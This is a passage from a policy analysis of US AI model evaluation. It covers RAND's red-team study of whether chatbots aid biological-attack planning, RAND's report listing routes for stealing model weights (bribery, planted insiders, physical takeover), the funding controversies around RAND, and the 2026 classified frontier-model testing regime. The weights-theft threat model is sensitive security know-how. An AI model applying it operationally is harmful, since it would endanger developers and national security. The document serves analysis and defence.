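The models changed even faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The SEI paper predicted that language models would support human security staff rather than work autonomously. RAND's 2026 study of AI agents showed that this prediction has held up poorly, but the advice to decide in advance whether a test is meant to measure support for staff or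 autonomous work is still sound.

Testers have made less progress on the last recommendation, separating capability from risk. In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that most efforts still focused on what models could do, when a proper risk assessment would also examine whether attackers were adopting them. However well testers design the challenges, a score of 76% doesn't show whether attackers are adopting a model. Testers would need evidence about real attackers, some of which reaches CERT/CC and AISIRT through the incidents they handle.

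## RAND's AI risk studies and their two sources of money

RAND mostly studies what people might do with AI and how governments and companies should respond, whereas the other four organizations test AI systems or build tools for testing them. One of its 2024 reports examined whether chatbots could help terrorists plan a biological attack, and another examined how developers can keep thieves from copying their models. Philanthropic gifts paid for the report on theft, and similar gifts drew RAND into a political dispute over who was shaping US policy on AI.

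### Where the FFRDCs end

RAND has been an independent non-profit since 1948 and does much more than run its four FFRDCs. Three of the four are defense centers. According to RAND, the Army and the Air Force each sponsor one, and the Office of the Secretary of War sponsors the third for the rest of the Defense Department. The four centers' listed research areas include weapons development and information systems, but none lists AI separately.

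The FFRDCs are part of larger research divisions that also have other customers. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the National Security Research Division runs the National Defense Research Institute, the FFRDC for the Secretary's office. Outside that center, the division works for the State Department, intelligence agencies beyond the Pentagon, allied countries' defense organizations and philanthropic foundations. It draws its project teams from more than 1,000 researchers across RAND. A researcher could therefore work on a secret Pentagon study one month and a foundation's project the next, under different rules.

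Much of RAND's paid research takes place outside the FFRDCs. According to Gallo, the four centers spent about $235 million in federal research money in fiscal year 2024. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give $426.5 million for all its contracts and grants that year. The centers' share, 55%, is approximate because the two figures come from different accounts.

The same statements show that RAND depends heavily on the government but that gifts are growing fast. In fiscal year 2025, federal agencies supplied 92% of its US contract and grant revenue, up from 89%. Gifts rose from $32.7 million to $96.7 million, or from 6% of total revenue to 17%. Donors restricted the use of about three quarters of the 2025 gifts. Gifts rose this much partly because RAND counts an unconditional promise in full when the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. The restricted gift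 money that RAND released for use rose more slowly, from $29.6 million to $44.9 million.

RAND says in its FAQ that it uses gifts and its endowment for research that is "too new or too urgent" for its usual clients. AI risk fitted that description in 2023, when few agencies had a budget for it.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped fund this work. The table lists six of its gifts, which total $32 million.

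| Date | Amount, $ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 5.5 | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | 10.5 | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a research fund |
| 2024 | 5.0 | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | 2.5 | Emerging technology fellowships and research |
| After July 2024 | 6.0 | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
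| May 2025 | 2.5 | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |

The details come from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, its separate notices for the April 2023 gift and the policy center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. These gifts account for only a small part of the 2025 increase. Even if RAND recorded the last four in that year, they would total $16 million of the $96.7 million.

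Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money, and he divided it among programs. This gave the donor less control over individual studies than a contract would have, while giving Matheny a great deal of control over a large sum. Open Philanthropy had chosen him partly because it admired his earlier work on technology and security. It also classed the gifts as part of its own program on risks from advanced AI, so it had a clear idea of the general subject.

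### Could a chatbot help plan a biological attack?

In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which tested whether language models made a biological attack easier to plan. The researchers were particularly concerned about individuals and groups without government backing, because they could easily get access to AI.

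The study was a red-team exercise in which experts played malicious groups and planned hypothetical attacks based on realistic scenarios. They did not attack the AI itself. RAND's newsletter article *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) explains that some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. Judges then scored how feasible each plan was. If the models had helped much, the teams that used them should have produced better plans.

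The study detected no difference. RAND summarized the finding by saying that the language models that existed at the time did not measurably change the risk.

That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the study had 15 groups of three people. He argued that neither this study nor another recent experiment on the same question should be treated as conclusive, and that both were more useful as guides to designing better research.

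With so few teams, a real effect is easy to miss. In a made-up example, five teams use only the internet, ten also use a chatbot, and judges score every plan from 1 to 9. Scores vary between teams with a standard deviation of one point because some teams are better than others. The two averages would have to differ by about 1.2 points to be significantly different on a standard statistical test. If the chatbot really improved plans by half a point, the experiment would miss the improvement more than four times out of five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 64 teams of each kind, or 384 people at three per team.

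Small teams make this worse, since one unusually capable person can change a team's score. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was on each team. They wanted future studies to test more models, involve more researchers and remove unhelpful sources of variation.

The average score is also an imperfect measure of this kind of danger. If a chatbot helped one team in fifteen a great deal and the others not at all, the average would barely change, but that one team is the one a government would worry about. A study of planning also doesn't test how people carry out a plan, and a model might help more or less with that than with the planning.

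The result applies to models from 2023, which several generations of much more capable ones have since replaced. RAND's research on hacking, described earlier, first gave a reassuring result, then a worrying one with the AI agents of 2026. Those findings can't be applied to biology, but they show why an agency shouldn't rely on a null result from an old model when deciding whether to trust a new one.

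It is harder to tell which of RAND's sources of money paid for the biological study. RAND's catalogue entry lists no funder. It credits the Global and Emerging Risks division and the Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, which the National Security Research Division lists as one of its four programs. Neither division is an FFRDC, although the National Security Research Division runs one.

### Five levels of protection against theft

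The funding of the other report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), is clearer. Its funding note credits "gifts from RAND supporters," so this was not work for a federal sponsor. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four co-authors wrote it at the Meselson Center, a small unit in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. Five of the six worked for RAND, and Lahav worked for Pattern Labs, a separate organization.

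The report focuses on a model's weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use once stolen. It cites an estimate of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Someone with a copy of a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights are also more practical to guard than the model's design, which is small enough for an engineer to remember.

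The researchers listed 38 routes an attacker could use to reach the weights and sorted them into nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others depend on people, including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. The list also includes a military takeover of the building. Most of the routes have been used in real attacks, and the researchers included a few others based on expert testimony.

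They then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs with little money to governments that make the theft a top priority, and matched each class to a security level. A company at level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and level 5 should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

To decide which defenses belong at which level, the researchers asked experts to score each route from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible) for each class of attacker. Suppose a way of getting data out of a computer with no network connection scores 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for the fourth and 4 for the fifth. Defenses against it would first appear at level 4, the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use it. The experts rated eight of the 38 routes infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for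 at least one of the two strongest.

Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds, so it understates the danger to a company that faces many. If each of ten independent attempts had a 20% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 89%. The scores are also for an imagined average technology company with basic security, so a high score for a route does not mean that a particular AI developer is exposed to it.

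The scores are based mostly on expert opinion. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked for frontier AI companies, four who used to, and six government security specialists. These are the people most likely to know how such companies protect their models, but the company staff also had an interest in a standard that others might use to judge their employers. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about powerful states, and most thought it highly uncertain whether attacks specific to AI were feasible. The levels are therefore least reliable at the top, where a mistake would matter most for national security.

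RAND wanted the levels to give companies and officials a common vocabulary. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in 2023 that tied a model's capabilities to the safety measures it would need. An official reading such a policy could ask which of the five levels the promised security would meet. Without a shared scale, two companies could both promise "strong security" and mean different things. But the scale does not show whether a company has reached the level it announces. Someone has to inspect the company's systems to establish that, and RAND's researchers did not.

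### The dispute of late 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required developers of powerful models to tell the government how they protected the weights. RAND had published an interim report on that subject the same year, with Matheny as a coauthor.

In December, Politico reported that RAND's researchers had significantly influenced the order and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated these claims and added others. Much of the criticism concerned effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many of them consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks. Critics say this concern distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

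Politico described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, as well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House. VentureBeat noted that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The Defense Department's rule against shared directors, described earlier, covers members of a contractor's board. The trust is separate from Anthropic's board, so the rule might not apply to his role.

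Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest case against RAND in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. He cited Politico's report that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, particularly for the reporting requirements in section 4. By Cruz's count, the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. Cruz argued that the rules would protect established AI companies from new competitors, and that RAND had personal and financial ties to those companies.

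Cruz also complained about RAND's government money. Homeland Security had paid RAND for research on misinformation, including a 2022 contract that it awarded without competition. Cruz saw this as part of a campaign to censor Americans online. He wanted a full account of RAND's part in the order and a list of every federal contract and grant since January 2021 related to AI or misinformation.

Some of the claims in Cruz's letter are weak. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came from Moskovitz. It did have ties to both companies through its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, who according to VentureBeat was married to Anthropic's president and had served on OpenAI's board. Cruz also wrote that Matheny was a member of Anthropic's trust, citing a 2023 announcement. VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on December 31, 2023,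 more than eight months before the letter.

RAND did not deny that it had helped. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A spokesperson later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, according to Cruz's letter. This is more modest than Politico's description, but the two are compatible because an initial recommendation can also be a substantial draft.

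Nevo gave VentureBeat a longer defense. He thought Politico's article had a "conspiratorial tone" and made ordinary policy advice look improper. He said RAND had advised officials for decades and that this was "literally what we do." He added that effective altruists had been among the few people working on AI safety until recently, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. On the rules for model weights, he said his center had neither worked on the order nor known about it, and that companies had made similar voluntary commitments to the White House months before the interim report.

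His point about the earlier commitments is good, because it means the idea of protecting weights did not depend on RAND's report. But his denial covers only his own center. It does not address Politico's claim that Alstott, who co-wrote both versions of the weights report, helped draft the order.

The public evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Cruz's. RAND helped shape the order while receiving millions of dollars from a donor that wanted stronger policy on AI risk. There is no evidence that the donor told RAND what to recommend, and it had little need to, since it had chosen a recipient whose views it already liked. This differs from bribery, and conflict-of-interest forms are not designed to catch it. Federal sponsors also tend to hire researchers whose outlook they share, but usually through contracts with a defined task.

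President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. RAND kept both sources of money despite the dispute. Open Philanthropy made at least four more gifts after the original press reports, and the federal share of RAND's US contracts and grants rose.

### The proposed NIST award

A second argument began at almost the same time. NIST was setting up the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and planned to fund outside research through it. On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about how the agency would choose the recipients.

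Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) describes a letter mainly about scientific quality. The lawmakers complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not received enough expert criticism. They did not want NIST to pay for invalid tests or for research that companies could keep secret, and they asked for a briefing on the grant process.

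VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that the members who sent the letter were particularly worried about a planned research partnership between NIST and RAND. It also cited Politico's account that they had criticized NIST for not announcing a competition.

The objection about competition has some merit because NIST sponsored a center at MITRE, not one at RAND. NIST might have been able to order work from one of RAND's centers through another department, but a direct award to RAND would have given NIST the convenience of the FFRDC arrangement without its safeguards.

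A NIST official responded the next month in an interview reprinted as Value The Markets' *Insider Q&A*. The official said that the agency was exploring "a competitive process" for cooperative research and that scientific independence was very important to it. The official thus addressed the complaint about procedure but neither confirmed nor denied a plan to fund RAND. None of these accounts reports that RAND received an award, so the episode is evidence only of what Congress feared.

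### What RAND promises each kind of funder

RAND says that all its research is held to the same commitment to quality and objectivity, however a project is funded, and that it does not advocate for particular policies. The second claim is in some tension with RAND's part in Executive Order 14110. An analyst who drafts language for an order at the White House's request may be giving technical help, but the language still favors one policy over others.

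RAND's *Research Integrity* contains more detailed commitments. RAND trains staff to avoid conflicts of interest, screens projects and requires people to disclose their interests. It also promises to publish findings openly and reveal who paid for published research. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, last revised in 2022, requires research teams to report their sources of support, methods and limitations "to the greatest extent feasible."

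None of these documents sets different standards for gifts and FFRDC work. Where the rules do differ, it is usually because of the funder. For example, RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research*, whose latest version took effect in July 2026, adds requirements for investigators funded by the Public Health Service because a federal regulation demands them. FFRDC work is likewise subject to the acquisition rules, the sponsor's approval of tasks and a review before each renewal. A gift carries only the conditions the donor attaches. Under the Open Philanthropy gift, RAND's president had much of the discretion over how to spend the money.

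Gift-funded work is probably easier to publish. RAND does classified research for the government and gives those findings only to officials, although it says that most of its work is unclassified and free to download. A foundation-funded study needs no agency's permission to be published unless it uses restricted information. This is one reason the weights report could set out all 38 routes of attack and explain how the experts had scored them.

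Gift-funded work can be less open about who paid for it. The funding note in the weights report reads "gifts from RAND supporters" and names no donors. VentureBeat reported that Open Philanthropy was among the donors behind the interim version. The final report also thanks Karnofsky for contributing to its editing, review or strategic thinking but doesn't mention his connection to Open Philanthropy, so a reader who didn't know who he was couldn't tell that someone tied to a donor had helped with the work. RAND publishes a general list of its funders, but the list doesn't show which donor paid for which study. RAND could fix this by naming the donors in each report, as it normally does with federal sponsors.

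## The 2026 classified model tests and the case for using research centers

President Trump revoked the AI order that RAND had helped shape, but in June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of the most capable AI models. The order assigns the tests to federal agencies and doesn't mention research centers. In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organization, proposed that FFRDCs check the agencies' work. It suggested four, including MITRE's defense center, Lincoln Laboratory and SEI.

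### How the tests are supposed to work

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. They also choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model."
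2. The director of the NSA, the Defense Department's code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, makes the official determination after consulting the White House and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
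4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer can then release the model generally. Section 3 does not authorize the government to require a license or permit.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on March 31 and to the public on April 20. The government could have the model from March 1, so its 30 days would end about three weeks before the public release.

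The second step is ambiguous. The order refers to "such a determination" just after mentioning both the threshold and the label, so the NSA director might set the threshold, apply it to each model, or do both. The Federation reads the order as giving the director both tasks.

A developer can keep its model out of the third step but has no right to contest the second. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank, wrote in a post reported by Breaking Defense (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In practice, the NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so the label matters most for models the agency can already get.

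### How voluntary the tests are

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump's order could not lawfully have created a licensing system because it doesn't invoke a statute that would allow one. But ten days after he signed it, the government stopped two models by other means.

On June 12, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau had never before used its powers to control access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit against the government. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models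 to partners the government had vetted.

Two think tanks that seldom agree concluded that the program amounted to licensing in practice: the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That seems a fair description of the pressure on developers, who know what happened to Anthropic, but not of the law, because a developer that declines the tests breaks no rule in the order.

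It is hard to tell whether any company has declined. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework on time but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went over the framework with officials on August 4.

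Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from people briefed on that meeting. They told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), published August 4, that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." During the review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model. The government would keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Reviewers would come from several parts of the administration.

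The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A research center could help fill this gap because it can test these models without the developer's permission. MITRE has already run its hacking tests on one such model, DeepSeek-R1.

The companies that attended could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies still didn't know how to start the process, who would review their models or exactly which models were covered. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) added that it was unclear whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments.

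### The records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold those covered by an exemption. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four federal offices for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It sued on September 1, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

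The government released 132 pages within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely redacted. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request. Six weeks later the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four defendants, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The table is based on the description of the withheld records in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

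| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified information, and exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps confidential, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

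The use of exemption 1 for the framework is odd because a White House official implied in August that the document was unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of it afterwards. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

The list of withheld records shows that the first message about trusted partners came five weeks before the framework, so the government was clearing partners before it had finished the rules. The government also said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that a company's chance of early access depends partly on whether it already buys from the developer.

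### Whether any research center takes part

No FFRDC is publicly known to take part in the tests. The order names none, reports of the August meeting mention only companies, and the withheld messages about partners went to AI labs. An agency could still have hired a center for classified work without announcing it.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not make clear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, or what resources they would have. The order relies on existing agency funds, so an agency that wanted a center's help would have to pay for it out of those funds.

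### The Federation's proposal

The main criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The paper recommends that the Defense Department name qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors. It suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, SEI, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), another non-profit that runs FFRDCs.

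Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before the government authorizes them. It also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

An assessor could catch problems with a score near the threshold. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, the threshold is 60, and a model solves 55. The NSA would conclude that the model isn't covered. But if the 100 tasks are a sample of everything an attacker might try, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the result can't show whether the model's true ability is above the threshold. The testers may also have given the model poor tools, and it might solve 70 tasks with better ones. An assessor could ask for more tasks, rerun some of them with better tools,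 and advise the NSA to treat scores just below the threshold as uncertain.

The proposal does not clearly separate assessing evaluation standards from assessing developers' models, and it assigns the centers each job in a different passage. The centers could assess the standards before any developer submits a model, which would take no time from the 30-day window. If a center also reviewed each model and needed ten days, the agencies would lose a third of their time. The Federation accepts that an assessor would add time and expense but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, staff and secure facilities.

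### Testing the arguments for the centers

Research centers have the advantage of cleared staff and secure buildings. Lincoln Laboratory has required all its employees to be able to get a clearance, and using an existing secure site is faster than building one. But the NSA has both too. It may lack people who know how to get the best performance out of a frontier model, a skill that a clearance doesn't provide.

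Public evidence that the centers have such people is mixed. MITRE has tested language models as attackers and SEI has written about how to design such tests, but Lincoln Laboratory's published testing tools are mainly for image models. A separate memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, described SEI's AI work as focused on defense needs and not on the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. It does not contradict the first memo, since a hacking benchmark is much narrower than a comprehensive evaluation, but it weakens the claim that SEI is ready to start.

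The centers also have limited staff time, and an assessment for the NSA would count toward the staff-year cap because the agency is part of the Defense Department.

Access to secret and proprietary data is a stronger argument for using research centers. The order requires protection for developers' intellectual property. A center could offer this more credibly than a commercial rival because the acquisition rules bar centers from competing with the developers.

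A developer might still object to giving another organization access to its models. Some of the ways RAND listed to steal a model's weights, such as bribery, get easier as more people have access. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details of many models. This objection applies mostly to reviewing individual models. To check whether a benchmark measures hacking well, a center would need the classified tasks and scores but could run the tasks on an open model.

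According to the Federation's laboratory memo, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Gallo notes that FFRDCs can avoid many such limits.

However, a center that is allowed to pay more may still not be able to match industry salaries. According to the memo, SEI has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per person. That has to cover offices, computers and other costs as well as pay, so the average salary must be lower. SEI could pay a few specialists far more than its average, but it could hardly hire a whole team at five times the government cap.

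The Federation expects that the freedom to do and publish important research will make up for some of the difference. That argument may hold for a laboratory that studies AI openly, but it is much less persuasive for classified tests, because a researcher who finds a flaw in the NSA's benchmark probably couldn't publish it.

Long experience with an agency helps with some parts of the job. SEI's CERT/CC, for example, would know which kinds of attack cause serious damage. That experience would also help Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the government set up under another section of the order to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. SEI also helped test the TrojAI detectors, so its staff know how to keep test material secret while others compete on it.

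Knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster than knowledge of how agencies and attackers behave. MITRE's multiple-choice hacking test and SEI's 2024 prediction about language models both soon became outdated. A center's institutional knowledge of agencies and attackers is therefore worth more than its knowledge of what models can do.

The Federation's last argument is that the centers take no money from developers, because their sponsoring agreements limit outside work. This is broadly true of the FFRDCs themselves, but their parent organizations have more freedom to take such work. Microsoft, which attended the August meeting, belongs to a MITRE research group that companies fund, and OpenAI co-wrote SEI's paper on cyber testing. Neither connection shows bias, but an agency should require each center and its parent to disclose such ties before the work begins.

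### Who sponsors the proposed assessors

The Federation cites the centers' working relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but the IDA center is too close to the NSA to provide the outside check the Federation wants. The NSA sponsors the center, so the center would be assessing a standard set by the agency that pays for its work and decides whether to renew its contract. The center's mathematicians could still help the NSA design the tests.

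The Defense Department sponsors the other three centers. They are further from the NSA, but the NSA is part of the same department, which would choose the assessors under the proposal.

Homeland Security and the Treasury share responsibility for section 3, and each already sponsors or co-sponsors an FFRDC that MITRE runs. Either department could ask its center to check the benchmark and send the report to all three departments, an option the Federation's list leaves out. The work would not count toward the Defense Department's staff-year cap, and the NSA would not control the contract. MITRE would still have a reason to keep the Defense Department happy, since the defense center accounted for about 60% of the federal research money that MITRE's six FFRDCs spent in fiscal year 2024.

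### Leaving the tests to agency staff

The simplest alternative is to let the NSA and its partner agencies do everything themselves. The NSA probably knows more about real attacks on computer networks than any of the centers, and fewer people would handle the benchmark and the models.

But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, so early access to a model that is good at hacking could be valuable to it for reasons other than testing. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but those limits aren't public. An outside assessor could check the benchmark, but someone would also have to inspect the access logs to solve this problem.

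Agencies may also disagree about who should do the testing. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about this. The order gave the decision to the NSA director and required the agencies only to consult Commerce, through NIST.

### Relying on CAISI

CAISI, NIST's AI testing center, has more experience with this kind of work than its small part in the order suggests. Since 2024, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have given NIST access to major new models for testing before and after public release. In May 2026 more developers agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

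The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, saw this as a reason not to build a new system. Developers could give CAISI their models a few weeks before release, and the government could respond to any threats through existing channels, without a new law. This would also keep the tester separate from the NSA.

CAISI's main weakness is its size. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told ABC 17 News that it lacks the technical staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing. It must also follow federal hiring rules, so more money would only partly solve the problem.

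CAISI is not necessarily more open than the NSA. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Senator Ted Budd's June *CAISI Letter* discusses reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the reports are true, moving the tests to CAISI would change who does them, but the public would not learn much more about the results.

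### Hiring commercial evaluators

Companies have long argued that they can do much of what FFRDCs do. Gallo cites a 2012 report in which the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, claimed that private firms were at least as good as FFRDCs at systems engineering. The council added that a 2009 law had led to many firms free of conflicts of interest. The council had an interest in making this case, but it conceded that FFRDCs have laboratories and specialized test facilities that neither the government nor for-profit contractors can match.

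The council's argument therefore applies more to MITRE's defense center, which does systems engineering, than to Lincoln Laboratory or SEI. The argument has become somewhat stronger for AI testing since 2012. For example, Irregular's scenario-based hacking tests are closer to what the benchmark requires than MITRE's multiple-choice questions are.

According to Gallo, the Defense Business Board concluded in 2016 that for-profit companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs. But in many cases it still found "sound reasons to give the work to FFRDCs". These included conflicts of interest, access to companies' confidential information and deep historical knowledge. The first two reasons apply especially to tests of unreleased models.

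Scale AI illustrates the difficulty. It evaluates models but also sells training data to the companies that build them, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. If Scale tested a model from OpenAI, it would be judging a competitor of its largest shareholder. A firm without such ties would be a better choice, though it would still need cleared staff and might hope to win the developer's business later.

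In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed that developers who opt in pay fees into a common system, and that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to audits. An auditor could then give a developer bad news without risking its next contract. The system would take time to set up, and auditors would still need clearances to work on the classified benchmark.

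### A new center for the Commerce Department

The Federation's laboratory memo proposes a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, to study and evaluate AI models for the Commerce Department. The ban on new Defense Department FFRDCs would not apply to it. It could hire outside the civil-service rules, and it would not depend on the NSA for its contract. The Federation suggests a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, which might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or a full laboratory closer to SEI in scale.

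Commerce would first have to show that existing sources could not meet the need effectively, which might be difficult if the Defense Department had already given the existing centers a similar job, as the Federation also proposes. Commerce would also need enough expertise of its own to judge the new center's work. The Federation would rely on CAISI for that, so the government would have to strengthen CAISI anyway.

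The greater problem is how long a new laboratory would take to set up. NIST announced its plan for the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded MITRE the contract 17 months later. If Commerce started in December 2026 and took the 18 months that the Federation considers typical, the new laboratory would open in mid-2028. The agencies would need someone else to check the benchmark until then.

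## What the centers publish and who decides

If a research center checks the NSA's benchmark, the public will probably never read its report. The agency that pays for a center's work usually decides who may see the results, and it has several chances to refuse their release. Suppose the intelligence office in the opening example belongs to the Defense Department and asks a center to test the launcher-finding software.

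### From the task order to the finished report

The office begins with a task order, which adds a specific job to the center's existing contract and states what the center must deliver. Under the FAR's *Research and Development Contracting*, research contracts must require reports that serve as a permanent record of the work. Under the same rules, agencies "should" share results with other agencies and the private sector, subject to each agency's own rules on security and data protection.

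The contract may also limit what the center can tell anyone else. DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, bars the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the contract or a related program outside its organization without written approval. That approval must come from the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. The center must ask at least 10 business days ahead and specify what it wants to release, in what form and why.

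The finished report on the launcher software might have three parts: how the testers blurred the pictures, how many launchers the software found, and which pictures it failed on. The center's staff can propose markings for each part, but the government decides. The office might classify the list of failures, treat the detection rates as CUI, and see no harm in releasing the blurring method. If all three are in one document, the strictest limit applies to the whole document, so the harmless method may be kept from the public along with the failures. The department therefore advises authors to put sensitive material in a separate annex when they can.

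### What the letters mean

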